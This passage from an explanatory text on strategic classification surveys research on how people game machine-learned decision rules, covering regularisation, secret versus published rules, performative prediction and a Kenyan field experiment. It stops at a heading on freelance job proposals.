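Programmers already shrink the weights in many machine-learned rules by adding a penalty for large weights, so that the rules don't fit accidents in their training data. The two standard versions are Ridge, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, and Lasso, which penalises the sum of their absolute values. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, show that the same penalties can also account for gaming.

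Suppose moving a feature by $d$ takes effort $d^2/2$. A person gains $w$ for each unit of a feature with weight $w$, so they move it by $w$ and raise their score by $w^2$. Over all the features, gaming inflates the score by the sum of the squared weights, which is the quantity Ridge penalises. Weights of 3 and 1 would add 10 to everyone's score, while weights of 2 and 2 would add 8. If people can instead move each feature a fixed distance with very little effort, and no further, the inflation is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which Lasso penalises.

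Hennessy and Goodhart add that standard penalties are wrong if the difficulty of changing a feature depends on the percentage change, so that going from 10 books to 20 is as hard as going from 100 to 200. For such cases, they propose that the programmer take each possible set of weights, work out how people would alter their features in response, and apply those changes to the training data. The programmer then picks the weights that produce the smallest errors.

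This requires training data from before anyone gamed the rule. It also requires knowing how much effort or money manipulation takes, which other researchers have tried to measure among phone users in Kenya. The paper deals mainly with predictable inflation. Frankel and Kartik say that most of the analysis in an earlier version concerns gaming that loses no information once the decision-maker allows for it. When people differ in gaming ability in ways nobody can see, a correction for the average amount of gaming will be too small for some and too large for others.

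### Equal treatment and broken promises

A gradual rule can give two identical candidates different results. If two people both score 60, a random draw may give a place to only one of them. Braverman and Garg acknowledge that the law may forbid this, because it can require the same decision for applicants with the same features.

But a cutoff also treats equally good candidates differently when some of them can't game. At a cutoff of 65, candidates with a natural level of 62 get in if they can game and are rejected if they can't. Even someone at 56 who can game gets a place ahead of someone at 64 who can't. Under the gradual rule, everyone at 62 has the same 70% chance, so luck decides which of them get in, rather than the ability to game, which often depends on money. Rejected candidates may still find the lottery harder to accept, because it is visible.

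The school may also be unable to keep its promise to use the draw. Once all the candidates have stayed at their natural levels, the school can see those levels, and it would make no mistakes if it dropped the draw and accepted everyone at 60 or above. The next year's candidates would expect this and climb to 60. Braverman and Garg prove that a school is always tempted to drop the draw when a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one, again assuming that all candidates are equally able to game.

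Several schools would have to coordinate their rules as well. Suppose two schools use the gradual rule with separate draws, and a candidate needs only one place. At a score of 56, the chance of getting at least one place is 19%, compared with 10% at a single school, so the first point above 55 is worth 1.9 points of effort but takes only 1. Everyone between 52.5 and 60 who can game would then raise their scores to 60. A gentler slope would prevent this, but the right slope depends on how many schools a candidate can apply to.

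Braverman and Garg address this by putting the randomness into the measurement and keeping the cutoff fixed. Suppose luck changes a test score by −5 to +5 points, with every value equally likely, and the school publishes a cutoff of 60. Someone at 58 passes if luck adds at least 2 points, which happens 30% of the time. The chances of acceptance are the same as under the gradual rule, so nobody gains by gaming, and the school again makes 25 mistakes.

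This time the school has no reason to break its promise. A candidate who scores 61 could have a natural level anywhere from 56 to 66 and is more likely to be qualified than not, while one who scores 59 is more likely to be unqualified. So the cutoff of 60 is still the school's best choice after it sees the scores. Braverman and Garg suggest that regulators may find it easier to limit the information a decision-maker receives than to make it ignore information it already has.

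In one example, two groups are equally qualified, but one finds gaming harder than the other. The best single cutoff is less accurate for the smaller group, whether that group finds gaming harder or easier. If the scores are noisy enough that nobody in either group games, the best cutoff is equally accurate for both, and sometimes more accurate overall than it would be with less noise.

Noise doesn't resolve the complaint about equal treatment, since two candidates at 60 can still get different results, now because of luck in the exam. Noise also discourages gaming only if candidates can't predict or control it. If they can resit the test and keep their better mark, they have two chances to pass, as they would with two schools, so climbing to 60 becomes worthwhile again for those who can do it.

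## Secret rules, retraining and imperfect responses

In practice, many decision-makers keep their rule secret and refit it to new data when it stops working, rather than trying to publish one that withstands gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) calls this combination of secrecy and refitting the "industry approach".

### Keeping the rule secret

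Candidates who don't know what a decision-maker measures can't aim for it. In Colombia, the jump at the poverty-score cutoff appeared only after the government had explained the formula to local officials. With a secret rule, the decision-maker also doesn't have to estimate manipulation costs. If the school's candidates knew nothing about its rule and stayed at their natural levels, the school would make no mistakes with a secret cutoff of 60.

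But candidates usually know something about a secret rule. Hardt and colleagues warned that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. In Germany, a campaign collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". They also pointed out that European data-protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

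The realistic alternative to an open rule is therefore one that candidates guess at. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure the difference with the price of opacity,

$$\text{price of opacity} = \mathrm{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \mathrm{err}(f, f),$$

where $f$ is the rule in use and $\hat{f}$ is what candidates think it is. The first term is the share of wrong decisions when candidates respond to their guess, and the second is the share when they respond to the real rule.

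Suppose the school secretly uses a cutoff of 70 and everyone believes it is 69. Candidates between 59 and 69 climb to 69 and fail. Those between 69 and 70 think they already pass, so they stay put and fail too. The school rejects all 100 qualified candidates between 60 and 70, and the climbers waste 500 points of effort. If everyone believes the cutoff is 71 instead, only the ten candidates between 60 and 61 lose their places, because they think they can't reach it.

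| Secret cutoff | What candidates believe | Mistakes | Mistakes if the cutoff were public | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 69 | 100 | 0 | 10 points |
| 70 | 71 | 10 | 0 | 1 point |
| 60 | 59 | 0 | 100 | −10 points |
| 60 | 61 | 90 | 100 | −1 point |

In this example, secrecy helps a school that hasn't adjusted for gaming and hurts one that has. A school that raises its cutoff to 70 relies on qualified candidates to climb 10 points, and they can't do that reliably if they don't know the cutoff.

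Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy raises the error rate whenever the share of candidates whose outcome it changes is more than twice the public rule's error rate. This is because secrecy can correct at most the mistakes that the public rule would have made. If the public rule is wrong about 5% of candidates and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%, then secrecy corrects mistakes for at most 5% of candidates and creates new ones for at least 7%, so the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

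In their simulation with a single feature, each candidate guessed the rule from some past decisions. With only a few examples per candidate, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points. With 100 examples the guesses were nearly right, but it was still about 30 points, because so many candidates aimed for the threshold and narrowly missed it.

The researchers also used 20,222 loan applications from the lending website Prosper. Secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by 4 points when they had 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the good applicants whom an open rule would have accepted. Secrecy therefore favours people who know others who have applied. The applications were real, but the researchers calculated how the applicants would respond. They also assumed that the lender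 had designed its rule for fully informed applicants. A lender that could predict its applicants' guesses would choose a different rule and do better.

### What candidates believe

Candidates may consider several possible rules instead of guessing one. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), candidates give each possible rule a probability and weigh their chance of acceptance against the effort. The decision-maker can narrow down the possibilities but can't lie. For example, a technology firm might tell applicants which programming topics its interviews will cover.

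Suppose the school always uses a cutoff of 60 but says only that it lies between 55 and 65, and candidates think every value in that range is equally likely. As under the gradual rule, each extra point seems to be worth exactly the effort it takes, so nobody changes their score. But the school makes no mistakes, because it applies a fixed cutoff instead of drawing lots, whereas the gradual rule made 25. If the announced range were any narrower, everyone within 10 points of the top of the range would raise their score to the top.

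Cohen and colleagues give an example with a larger gain. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, only candidates at 1.9 or above are qualified, and acceptance is worth the effort of raising a score by 1. Even with the highest possible public cutoff, 2, everyone above 1 raises their score to 2, and the rule is right only 55% of the time. If candidates instead believe there is a 90% chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, a candidate at 1.5 stops at 1.8, because the last 0.2 would raise the chance of acceptance by only 10 percentage points. Only candidates who start above 1.9 are close enough to 2 for the final step to be worthwhile. If the true cutoff is 2, the rule is then right every time.

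In both examples, the school depends on candidates staying uncertain about a cutoff that never changes. Candidates would probably learn where it is from a few years of results.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result that holds for a score like the school's and any cutoff at or above the true standard. Leaving candidates with their existing beliefs never lets in more unqualified people than publishing the cutoff does, but publishing it never rejects more qualified people than any degree of secrecy does. The choice therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse. A welfare office worried about turning away poor families has more reason to be open than a bank worried about bad loans. The accuracy a decision-maker loses by disclosing its rule has to be measured, and Björkegren and colleagues studied it in Kenya.

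### Refitting the rule

A lender that refits its rule every year learns from borrowers who responded to last year's rule. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this feedback loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. Gaming is one way this happens, but a bank can also make a default more likely by predicting it and charging the borrower a high interest rate.

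Let $\theta$ be the rule, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that appear once the rule is in use, and $\ell$ the loss from a wrong prediction. The performative risk is the average loss after people have responded:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z; \theta).$$

An optimal rule has the lowest performative risk. A stable rule, $\theta_S$, only has to be the best rule for the data it produces:

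$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\,\ell(Z; \theta).$$

Anyone who refits a stable rule gets the same rule back, even if a different rule would lead to better data.

The school can get stuck in this way. Suppose it publishes a cutoff of 60, then raises it by a point whenever the latest results show that it would have made fewer mistakes by refusing everyone who scored exactly at the cutoff. The cutoff rises to 65 and stays there, because 65 is the lowest cutoff at which refusing those candidates would not reduce mistakes. The school still makes 50 mistakes at 65. It would make none at 70, but it can't tell from the results at 65 who would have raised their scores to 70.

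The college that used test scores to set scholarships has the same problem. Its fixed point, a weight of 0.68, is stable, while the optimal weight is 0.59. If the college starts with a weight of 1 and refits each year to the latest scores, it will then use weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settle at 0.68.

If the test were three times as easy to manipulate, the weight would never settle. A high weight leads to heavy gaming, so the next refit recommends a low one. Students then stop gaming, the scores look reliable again, and the weight goes back up. The weight would eventually alternate between about 0.87 and 0.13. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review, describes methods that slow down refitting to prevent such large jumps. If this college moved only halfway to the recommended weight each year, the weight would go from 1 to 0.55, then to 0.41, and settle at 0.40.

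Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable rule if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far they can shift for each unit of change in the rule. For the loss, $\gamma$ is how sharply it curves around its lowest point, and $\beta$ is how quickly its slope can change when the data or the rule changes. Each refit moves the rule at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far as the one before. If that ratio is 0.5, an initial change of 1 shrinks to less than 0.01 after seven more refits. If the ratio is 1 or more, refitting may go on forever.

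The condition is stricter than necessary. The researchers simulated borrowers who could alter three of ten features in a credit dataset. Refitting settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low but never settled when it was high. They also tried a method that adjusts the rule by one small step per round. It too settled at low sensitivities, even though none of the settings they tried met their theorem's condition for that method.

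The theory doesn't require the decision-maker to know anyone's manipulation costs. As Podimata points out, it assumes that people's responses change smoothly with the rule, rather than deriving those responses from what people want. Cutoffs often violate this assumption, because moving a cutoff slightly can make a whole group of candidates start or stop trying to reach it.

Even when refitting converges, the result may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal rules are close together when sensitivity is low enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example that meets the condition for convergence and still settles on the rule with the highest performative risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a much wider range of learning methods converge to stability, though not necessarily to a more accurate rule. A method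 qualifies if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### A thousand rounds of refitting

Björkegren and colleagues ran a simulation that shows how slow refitting can be. In it, a policymaker pays people according to three kinds of behaviour. The first predicts the right payment far better than the others but is also the easiest to change. People who naturally do a lot of it are ten times as good at gaming as everyone else.

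An ordinary statistical rule gives the first behaviour a weight of about 3. If nobody responds to the rule, its average squared error is 0.27. But a skilled person can raise the behaviour by about 30 units, which adds about 90 to their payment, while natural levels mostly differ by only a unit or two. When people respond this way, the error rises to 3,961. The policymaker then refits the rule repeatedly, using the data from all previous rounds.

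| Rule | Average squared error after people respond |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 3,961 |
| After 1 refit | 626 |
| After 2 refits | 8.4 |
| After 3 refits | 4.4 |
| After 100 refits | 2.1 |
| After 1,000 refits | 1.96 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 1.94 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first two refits, but by then the policymaker has used two disastrous rules. A policymaker who can refit every hour may accept this, but a university that admits students once a year would need a thousand years to finish the process. Refitting only to the latest round doesn't help, because the rule then swings between high and low weights on the first behaviour and never settles.

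The strategy-robust rule gives the first behaviour a weight of only 0.5. It makes large errors if nobody games it, with an average squared error of 9.2, and it depends on knowing the manipulation costs. When the researchers assumed that costs were twice as high as they were, and ignored how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another, the rule's error rose to 10.8. Two refits then reduced it to 2.5. Starting with a rough estimate of costs and then refitting therefore avoided the worst problems of both methods. The researchers chose the numbers to show how standard approaches can fail, so the simulation doesn't show how often they fail this badly.

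### Who moves first

So far the decision-maker has announced a rule and candidates have responded. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that this order depends on who updates faster. If an email provider keeps the same spam filter for months, the provider leads and spammers write messages to get past the filter. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead and have to anticipate how the filter will react.

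Ride-hailing companies' pricing software reacts almost immediately to a shortage of drivers. Groups of drivers have exploited this by logging off together, waiting for fares to rise, and then logging back on.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides can gain when candidates lead. Their proof is for logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and assumes that candidates want a high score and can't change their true quality. One possible reason for the result is that candidates who expect the decision-maker to adjust quickly for gaming have less to gain from it, so they may not bother.

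The model treats candidates as a group with a common strategy, which suits the drivers who logged off together. A single university applicant has little reason to hold back, because one person's score hardly affects the rule. A university also can't react quickly, because it takes years to find out which students graduate.

Competition between decision-makers matters as well. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) models several banks, each of which sets a moderate or a strict requirement. Good borrowers can apply as they are or pay to strengthen their applications. Bad borrowers can fake an application cheaply or pay more to become creditworthy. Banks and borrowers occasionally compare themselves with others of their kind and tend to copy those who are doing better, rather than calculating a best response.

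If moderate banks can't detect fakes, borrowers end up either faking or paying too much to satisfy the banks. Bad outcomes for borrowers generally become more common as the number of banks falls, though not always steadily. They can persist even if every bank detects every fake. The model's payoffs suggest this is because a strict bank gains nothing by relaxing its requirement once all good borrowers strengthen their applications and all bad ones fake. At that point, moderate and strict banks accept the same people and earn the same profit.

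### Candidates who misjudge

Most of these models assume that candidates calculate their best response correctly, which can be unrealistic even in theory. Cohen and colleagues prove that when a candidate is unsure which of many rules applies, the number of steps in the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of rules.

Cohen and colleagues describe a model by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021) in which each candidate responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, shifted by a random amount. Suppose the school's candidates misjudge the cutoff by up to 5 points in either direction, with every error equally likely.

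| Published cutoff | Mistakes if candidates judge it correctly | Average mistakes if they misjudge it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 37.5 |
| 65 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 0 | 62.5 |

When the cutoff is 70, half of the candidates who need to raise their scores think it is lower and stop short. Some of the others think it is higher and give up. These errors keep out only qualified candidates, because nobody below 60 would have passed anyway. When the cutoff is 60, the same errors keep out only unqualified candidates. A cutoff of 70 is therefore the best choice if candidates know exactly where it is, but the worst of the three if they make these errors.

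Other errors are more predictable. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) draws on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and exaggerate small chances. In the paper's example, people often react more strongly to a possible loss of $80 than to an equally likely gain of $100.

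Someone who weighs effort against a place in that way would raise their score by less than 8 points for a place worth 10. At a cutoff of 70, the school would reject more than 20 qualified candidates. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence, because the decision-maker has guarded against gaming that doesn't happen. Under-defence is the opposite error, in which candidates raise their scores further than the decision-maker expected, perhaps because they fear rejection.

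Candidates who exaggerate small chances would also undermine the gradual rule. A candidate at 55 who treats a 10% chance of a place as 20% would gain by climbing to 56.

Lv and colleagues propose training rules on simulated candidates who have all three biases, and report that such rules are robust on artificial and real data. With a single cutoff, though, the school only needs to know that candidates climb 8 points instead of 10, not why.

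### Unknown and changing costs

Getting that distance slightly wrong does little harm in the school example, because candidates are evenly spread. If they will climb 11 points instead of 10, a cutoff of 70 admits ten unqualified candidates, or 1% of the population. Suppose instead that half the candidates are unqualified, with a natural level of 59.5, and the other half are qualified, with a natural level of 60.5. The same cutoff then admits everyone if they will climb 11 points and nobody if they will climb only 9, so the school is wrong about half of them in either case.

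Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove a general version of this for linear rules and a broad class of costs. However small the error in the assumed costs of changing different features, there is some population for which a rule that looks perfect under those assumptions does no better than a coin toss. They construct that population to be as unfavourable as possible, so the theorem doesn't show that small errors usually cause such failures. But a decision-maker who knows nothing about how candidates are distributed can't rule one out.

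Refitting would reveal the error, but some decision-makers can't risk a bad first round. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give financial regulation and vaccination during an epidemic as examples. They recommend listing all the costs that seem plausible and choosing the rule whose worst result across the list is least bad. If the school believes candidates will climb between 8 and 16 points, its safest cutoff is 72, with at most 40 mistakes. If it kept the cutoff at 70 because a 10-point climb seemed most likely, it could make 60 mistakes.

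The rule itself can also change costs. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of American colleges that made entrance tests optional during the pandemic. Demand for test preparation fell, and so did its price, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

Suppose so many people start selling coaching in response to the school's cutoff of 70 that each point takes half as much effort the following year. Candidates can then raise their scores by 20 points instead of 10, and the same cutoff admits 100 unqualified candidates. A cutoff of 80 would keep them out, but the average effort required of qualified candidates would double from 1.25 to 2.5 units.

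Alhanouti and colleagues model a college that chooses this year's rule with next year's costs in mind, though it knows only the range those costs could fall in. In simulations based partly on real admissions data, this college accepted somewhat worse results in the first year and made up for them in the second. It gained partly because it was prepared for a range of costs and partly because its first rule changed later costs in a way that limited gaming.

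Changes in how hard it is to game a rule are also a problem for the theory of refitting. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a rule produces the same data whenever the decision-maker uses it. But if each year's rule changes how hard gaming is the next year, applicants could respond differently when a college returns to an old rule.

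## A field experiment with phone users in Kenya

Researchers usually test strategy-robust rules by calculating how people would respond to them. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested theirs on people in Nairobi, who earned money according to how they used their phones. The fieldwork ended in January 2020, and EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists the article in the *American Economic Review* for 2026. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) describe the design in more detail in the online appendix of August 2026. The appendix and the manuscript of October 2025 give the same average errors for the rules that participants actually faced, but some of the other average errors differ by up to 3 cents. Where they differ, the figures below are from the manuscript.

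### Guessing a person's income from their phone

Many Kenyans borrow from apps that decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. Around 2018, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Applicants therefore have a reason to work out how the apps decide. One swindler used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

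Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid people for resembling a certain kind of person. They worked with the Busara Center, a research centre in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adult smartphone owners who agreed to install an app called Smart Sensing. The app ran in the background and collected more than 1,000 measures of phone use, covering calls, texts, other apps, battery level and location.

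Each Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday afternoon. Participants had to accept it before they saw it, so they couldn't hold out for one they liked. In control weeks they earned the same amount however they used their phones, which showed how they normally used them. In other weeks they gained or lost a randomly chosen amount for one habit. For example, some earned 12 shillings, about 12 US cents, for each call they received. The researchers estimated the manipulation costs from how participants responded to these incentives.

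In the last eight weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that they were high earners, for example. Other challenges were about intelligence (measured by a puzzle test), marital status, technical skill, number of friends, and how much people called or texted. The researchers had already recorded these characteristics, so they knew what each person should receive.

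The experiment randomly determined whether a participant faced an ordinary rule or a strategy-robust one, and whether the app disclosed it. Participants always knew the characteristic and the reward. When the rule was disclosed, they also saw the formula in everyday language and a calculator with sliders for trying out different numbers of calls and texts. Once participants had seen a formula for a characteristic, they never got a hidden challenge for the same one.

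### Fitting a rule to the behaviour it will cause

The researchers fitted the ordinary rule to the control weeks with a Lasso penalty, as if people would go on using their phones as before. The strategy-robust rule minimises the error after people have responded:

$$(\hat\alpha, \hat\beta) = \arg\min_{\alpha,\,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y_i - \alpha - \beta'(x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big].$$

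Here $y_i$ is the correct payment for person $i$, $x_i$ lists that person's natural levels, $\beta$ lists the weights and $\alpha$ is a constant. The matrix $C_i$ contains the person's manipulation costs. The term $C_i^{-1}\beta$ is the change in behaviour that the weights cause. Without it, the formula would describe ordinary least squares.

Changing a single habit by $d$ units takes effort worth $cd^2/2$, so someone who earns $\beta$ per unit changes it by $\beta/c$. For each set of weights it tries, the computer calculates how people would behave in response and measures the error on that behaviour. Future participants' gaming abilities are unknown, so it averages over a range of abilities estimated from the earlier challenges.

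The researchers added the Lasso penalty to this rule as well and limited both rules to three habits so that participants could read and understand them on a small screen.

### How hard it is to change each habit

The table gives some of the estimated costs, and the response they imply from a typical person who earns 1 cent per unit.

| Habit | Cost $c$, in cents | Increase per week for 1 cent each |
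|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Number of people who send texts | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Variability of texts sent between weekdays | 28.15 | 0.04 |

Texts are much easier to change than calls, and making calls is easier than getting other people to call. Receiving texts is almost as easy as sending them, probably because friends reply. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because making one's texting more variable by one text is a bigger change than sending one more text.

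The estimates for some habits are very large, such as over 3 million for the average length of a call. That figure means that participants hardly reacted to the reward. It isn't a precise measurement, because the estimation method is weighted towards the assumption that people can't change a habit.

Rewarding one habit sometimes changed another. When participants earned money for missed incoming calls, they sent about four more texts for each cent offered, perhaps asking friends to call them. But most of these side effects were too uncertain to use, so the researchers left them out of the model.

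People also differed in gaming ability. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier to change their habits. Visible traits like this did not explain most of the variation. Someone at the 90th percentile found gaming twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences were largest for the habits that were easiest to change on average. A high number of texts may therefore reflect gaming ability more than income, the problem Frankel and Kartik described in theory. The strategy-robust method usually gives these easily changed habits less weight.

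For example, the ordinary rule for income added 0.63 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The strategy-robust rule added 0.54 cents per call but subtracted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It ignored the total number of texts received and subtracted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a number that is somewhat harder to change.

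### What disclosure did to accuracy

The researchers measured error as the square root of the average squared gap between what people earned and what they should have earned. The table gives the averages over all the characteristics.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, when the rule didn't affect pay | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule in use but hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
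| Rule in use and disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

As expected, the ordinary rule was slightly better at predicting behaviour that nobody had a reason to change. Once participants knew the rules, the strategy-robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference that chance would rarely produce ($p = 0.021$). When the rules were hidden, the difference between them was small and less certain ($p = 0.089$). For income alone, the strategy-robust rule also did better when disclosed, but with fewer than 100 participant-weeks for each rule, this could easily have been chance.

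Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Switching from a hidden ordinary rule to a disclosed strategy-robust one raised the error by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the strategy-robust method made the increase in error from disclosure 59% smaller (standard error 18.7 points).

The 9.3% figure is relevant to a lender that now keeps an ordinary rule secret and is considering publishing a better one. Disclosure alone raised the strategy-robust rule's error from $3.71 to $4.13, or by about 11%. Disclosure made decisions worse by either measure, so the method reduced the conflict between openness and accuracy but didn't end it.

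Participants who saw the formula usually understood it. Across all the disclosed rules, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that paid more, compared with 38% when the rules were hidden. For example, people trying to look like high earners without seeing the rule seem to have sent more texts, which the rule penalised, though the change was too small to rule out chance.

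The model predicted the error of the disclosed strategy-robust rules closely ($4.02, against an actual $4.13) but greatly overestimated the error of the ordinary rules ($7.78, against an actual $4.64). Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by avoiding weights that would lead to heavy gaming, even when it can't predict exactly how much gaming there would be. If so, rough estimates of manipulation costs may be good enough.

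A further check supports the comparison between the rules but casts some doubt on the estimated cost of transparency. Some participants had earlier received rewards for the same habits that their final rule measured, so their own responses had helped to estimate the costs of changing those habits. When these participants are excluded, the disclosed rules had errors of $4.68 for the ordinary rule and $4.11 for the strategy-robust one, which still did better. But the hidden rules now had higher errors than the disclosed ones, at $5.12 and $4.41 respectively. The errors for the hidden rules are imprecise, with standard errors of $0.45 and $0.27, so they are poor evidence that disclosure helps. They do make the 23% and 9.3% estimates less secure than the finding that the strategy-robust rule beat the ordinary one when both were disclosed.

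### Cheaper ways to estimate the costs

A lender may not want to spend months paying people to change their habits, so the researchers tested whether a survey could produce similar estimates. They asked 158 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 13 people with relevant expertise to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards. One question was how many texts a typical person who sends 55 a week would send if paid 2 cents for each. The experimental estimates imply about 112. The online workers earned a bonus for accurate answers, and the most accurate expert won $50.

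The survey estimates were only loosely related to the experimental ones, with a correlation of 0.30. Respondents knew that texts were easier to change than calls but greatly underestimated the difference. Based on their answers, the number of texts sent was about 1.4 times as easy to change as the number of calls made, but in the experiment it was about 14 times as easy.

The researchers then used the survey estimates to design rules, and calculated how those rules would perform if people behaved as the experiment suggested. They made the same calculation for a simpler approach, which drops the half of the habits that are easiest to change and fits an ordinary rule to the rest.

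| Predicted error of a disclosed rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.88 | $4.988 |
| Easiest half of habits banned | $3.60 | $4.991 |
| Strategy-robust, costs from survey | $3.64 | $4.989 |
| Strategy-robust, costs from experiment | $3.59 | $4.975 |

For income, the survey achieved about four-fifths of the experiment's improvement. For intelligence it achieved none, but there was hardly any to gain. The simple ban did almost as well as the full method for income, which suggests that the more complicated estimator isn't always necessary. However, the ban relied on the experiment to identify the habits that were easiest to change, and someone who guessed might choose the wrong ones.

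None of the survey-based rules went into use, so this test compares the survey only with the researchers' own model, and it covers only two characteristics. In a similar simulation of repeated refitting, the ordinary method came close to the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse again.

### How far the results apply

The phone data were poor predictors, explaining less than 3% of the differences between people in either income or intelligence. The correct payment for intelligence was $10 for people above the median and nothing for the rest, so paying everyone $5 would have given an error of about $5.00. The ordinary rule's error was only slightly lower, at $4.97, even when nobody gamed it. A lender with better data would have more accuracy to lose to gaming, and might also have more reason to put large weights on habits that borrowers can change.

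Björkegren and colleagues also chose characteristics partly because the two rules for them differed. That made sense for a stress test, but the strategy-robust rule would probably have a smaller advantage for a characteristic chosen at random.

The payments were small compared with the value of a job or a university place. Average weekly earnings were close to $4.80, the size of a typical Kenyan phone loan at the time, and participants didn't have to pay the money back. But gaming could change only part of the payment. Based on estimates of how hard it was to change phone use, a typical participant facing the ordinary income rule would send about 11 fewer texts, make one more call and earn about 5 cents more. Someone who could gain a whole loan by passing a cutoff would probably try harder, but the experiment didn't test this because payments rose gradually with the score, as in Frankel and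 Kartik's scholarship example.

Each challenge lasted less than a week, so participants had little time to share tricks or learn from their mistakes, whereas the swindler with 30 SIM cards took months. On the other hand, real lenders don't give applicants the formula and a calculator, so the disclosed challenges may have made gaming easier than it usually is. Real credit rules also tend to use far more than three features, which would make a published rule harder to understand but give people more ways to game it.

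The participants were volunteers who owned smartphones and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Some came from lists of people who had taken part in earlier experiments. The volunteers may have been unusually willing to follow instructions for money. About 970 were still active in January 2020. The researchers departed in several ways from the plan they had registered in advance, and they lost one of the last eight weeks to a server failure.

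Gaming couldn't change any of the outcomes. Sending fewer texts doesn't make a person richer, and the researchers had recorded each person's number of friends before the final challenges began. This fits the theory's assumption that true quality is fixed, and it makes the errors easy to interpret. It also means the experiment can't show how a strategy-robust rule would perform when some of the effort brings real improvement, as when a borrower pays off a debt to raise a credit score.

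As of October 2025, Björkegren and colleagues knew of no other study that had estimated such a rule, put it into use and evaluated it while people were trying to game it.

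## Generative AI and the cost of a written application

Björkegren and colleagues paid phone users for months to learn how hard it was to change each habit. One kind of manipulation suddenly became easier in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes fluent text on request. Job applicants could now tailor a letter to any advert within seconds.

Employers had read tailored letters partly as evidence of effort, because applicants who were suited to the job, or really wanted it, were more likely to make that effort. Spence's model helps to explain when reducing the effort required does harm.

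### Spence's example with cheaper letters

Spence's numbers can also describe a letter, with $y$ as its quality instead of an amount of education. If a writing tool halves the cost of each unit for both kinds of worker, the range of requirements that separates them rises from 1–2 to 2–4, so employers only have to double their standards to tell them apart. The workers save nothing, because the lowest useful requirement, just above 2, costs a productive worker 0.5, as much as the old requirement of 1 did.

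| Cost per unit, less productive | Cost per unit, more productive | Requirements that sort workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | between 1 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | between 2 and 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | between 4 and 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | none |

But a letter can only get so good, because once it answers every point in the advert, the applicant has little left to add. If writing a letter now takes half the effort and the best possible letter scores below 2, everyone will meet any requirement employers can set. However good letters can get, sorting also fails if the tool helps weaker applicants so much that a letter takes them no more effort than it takes stronger ones.

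### Proposals on Freelancer.com

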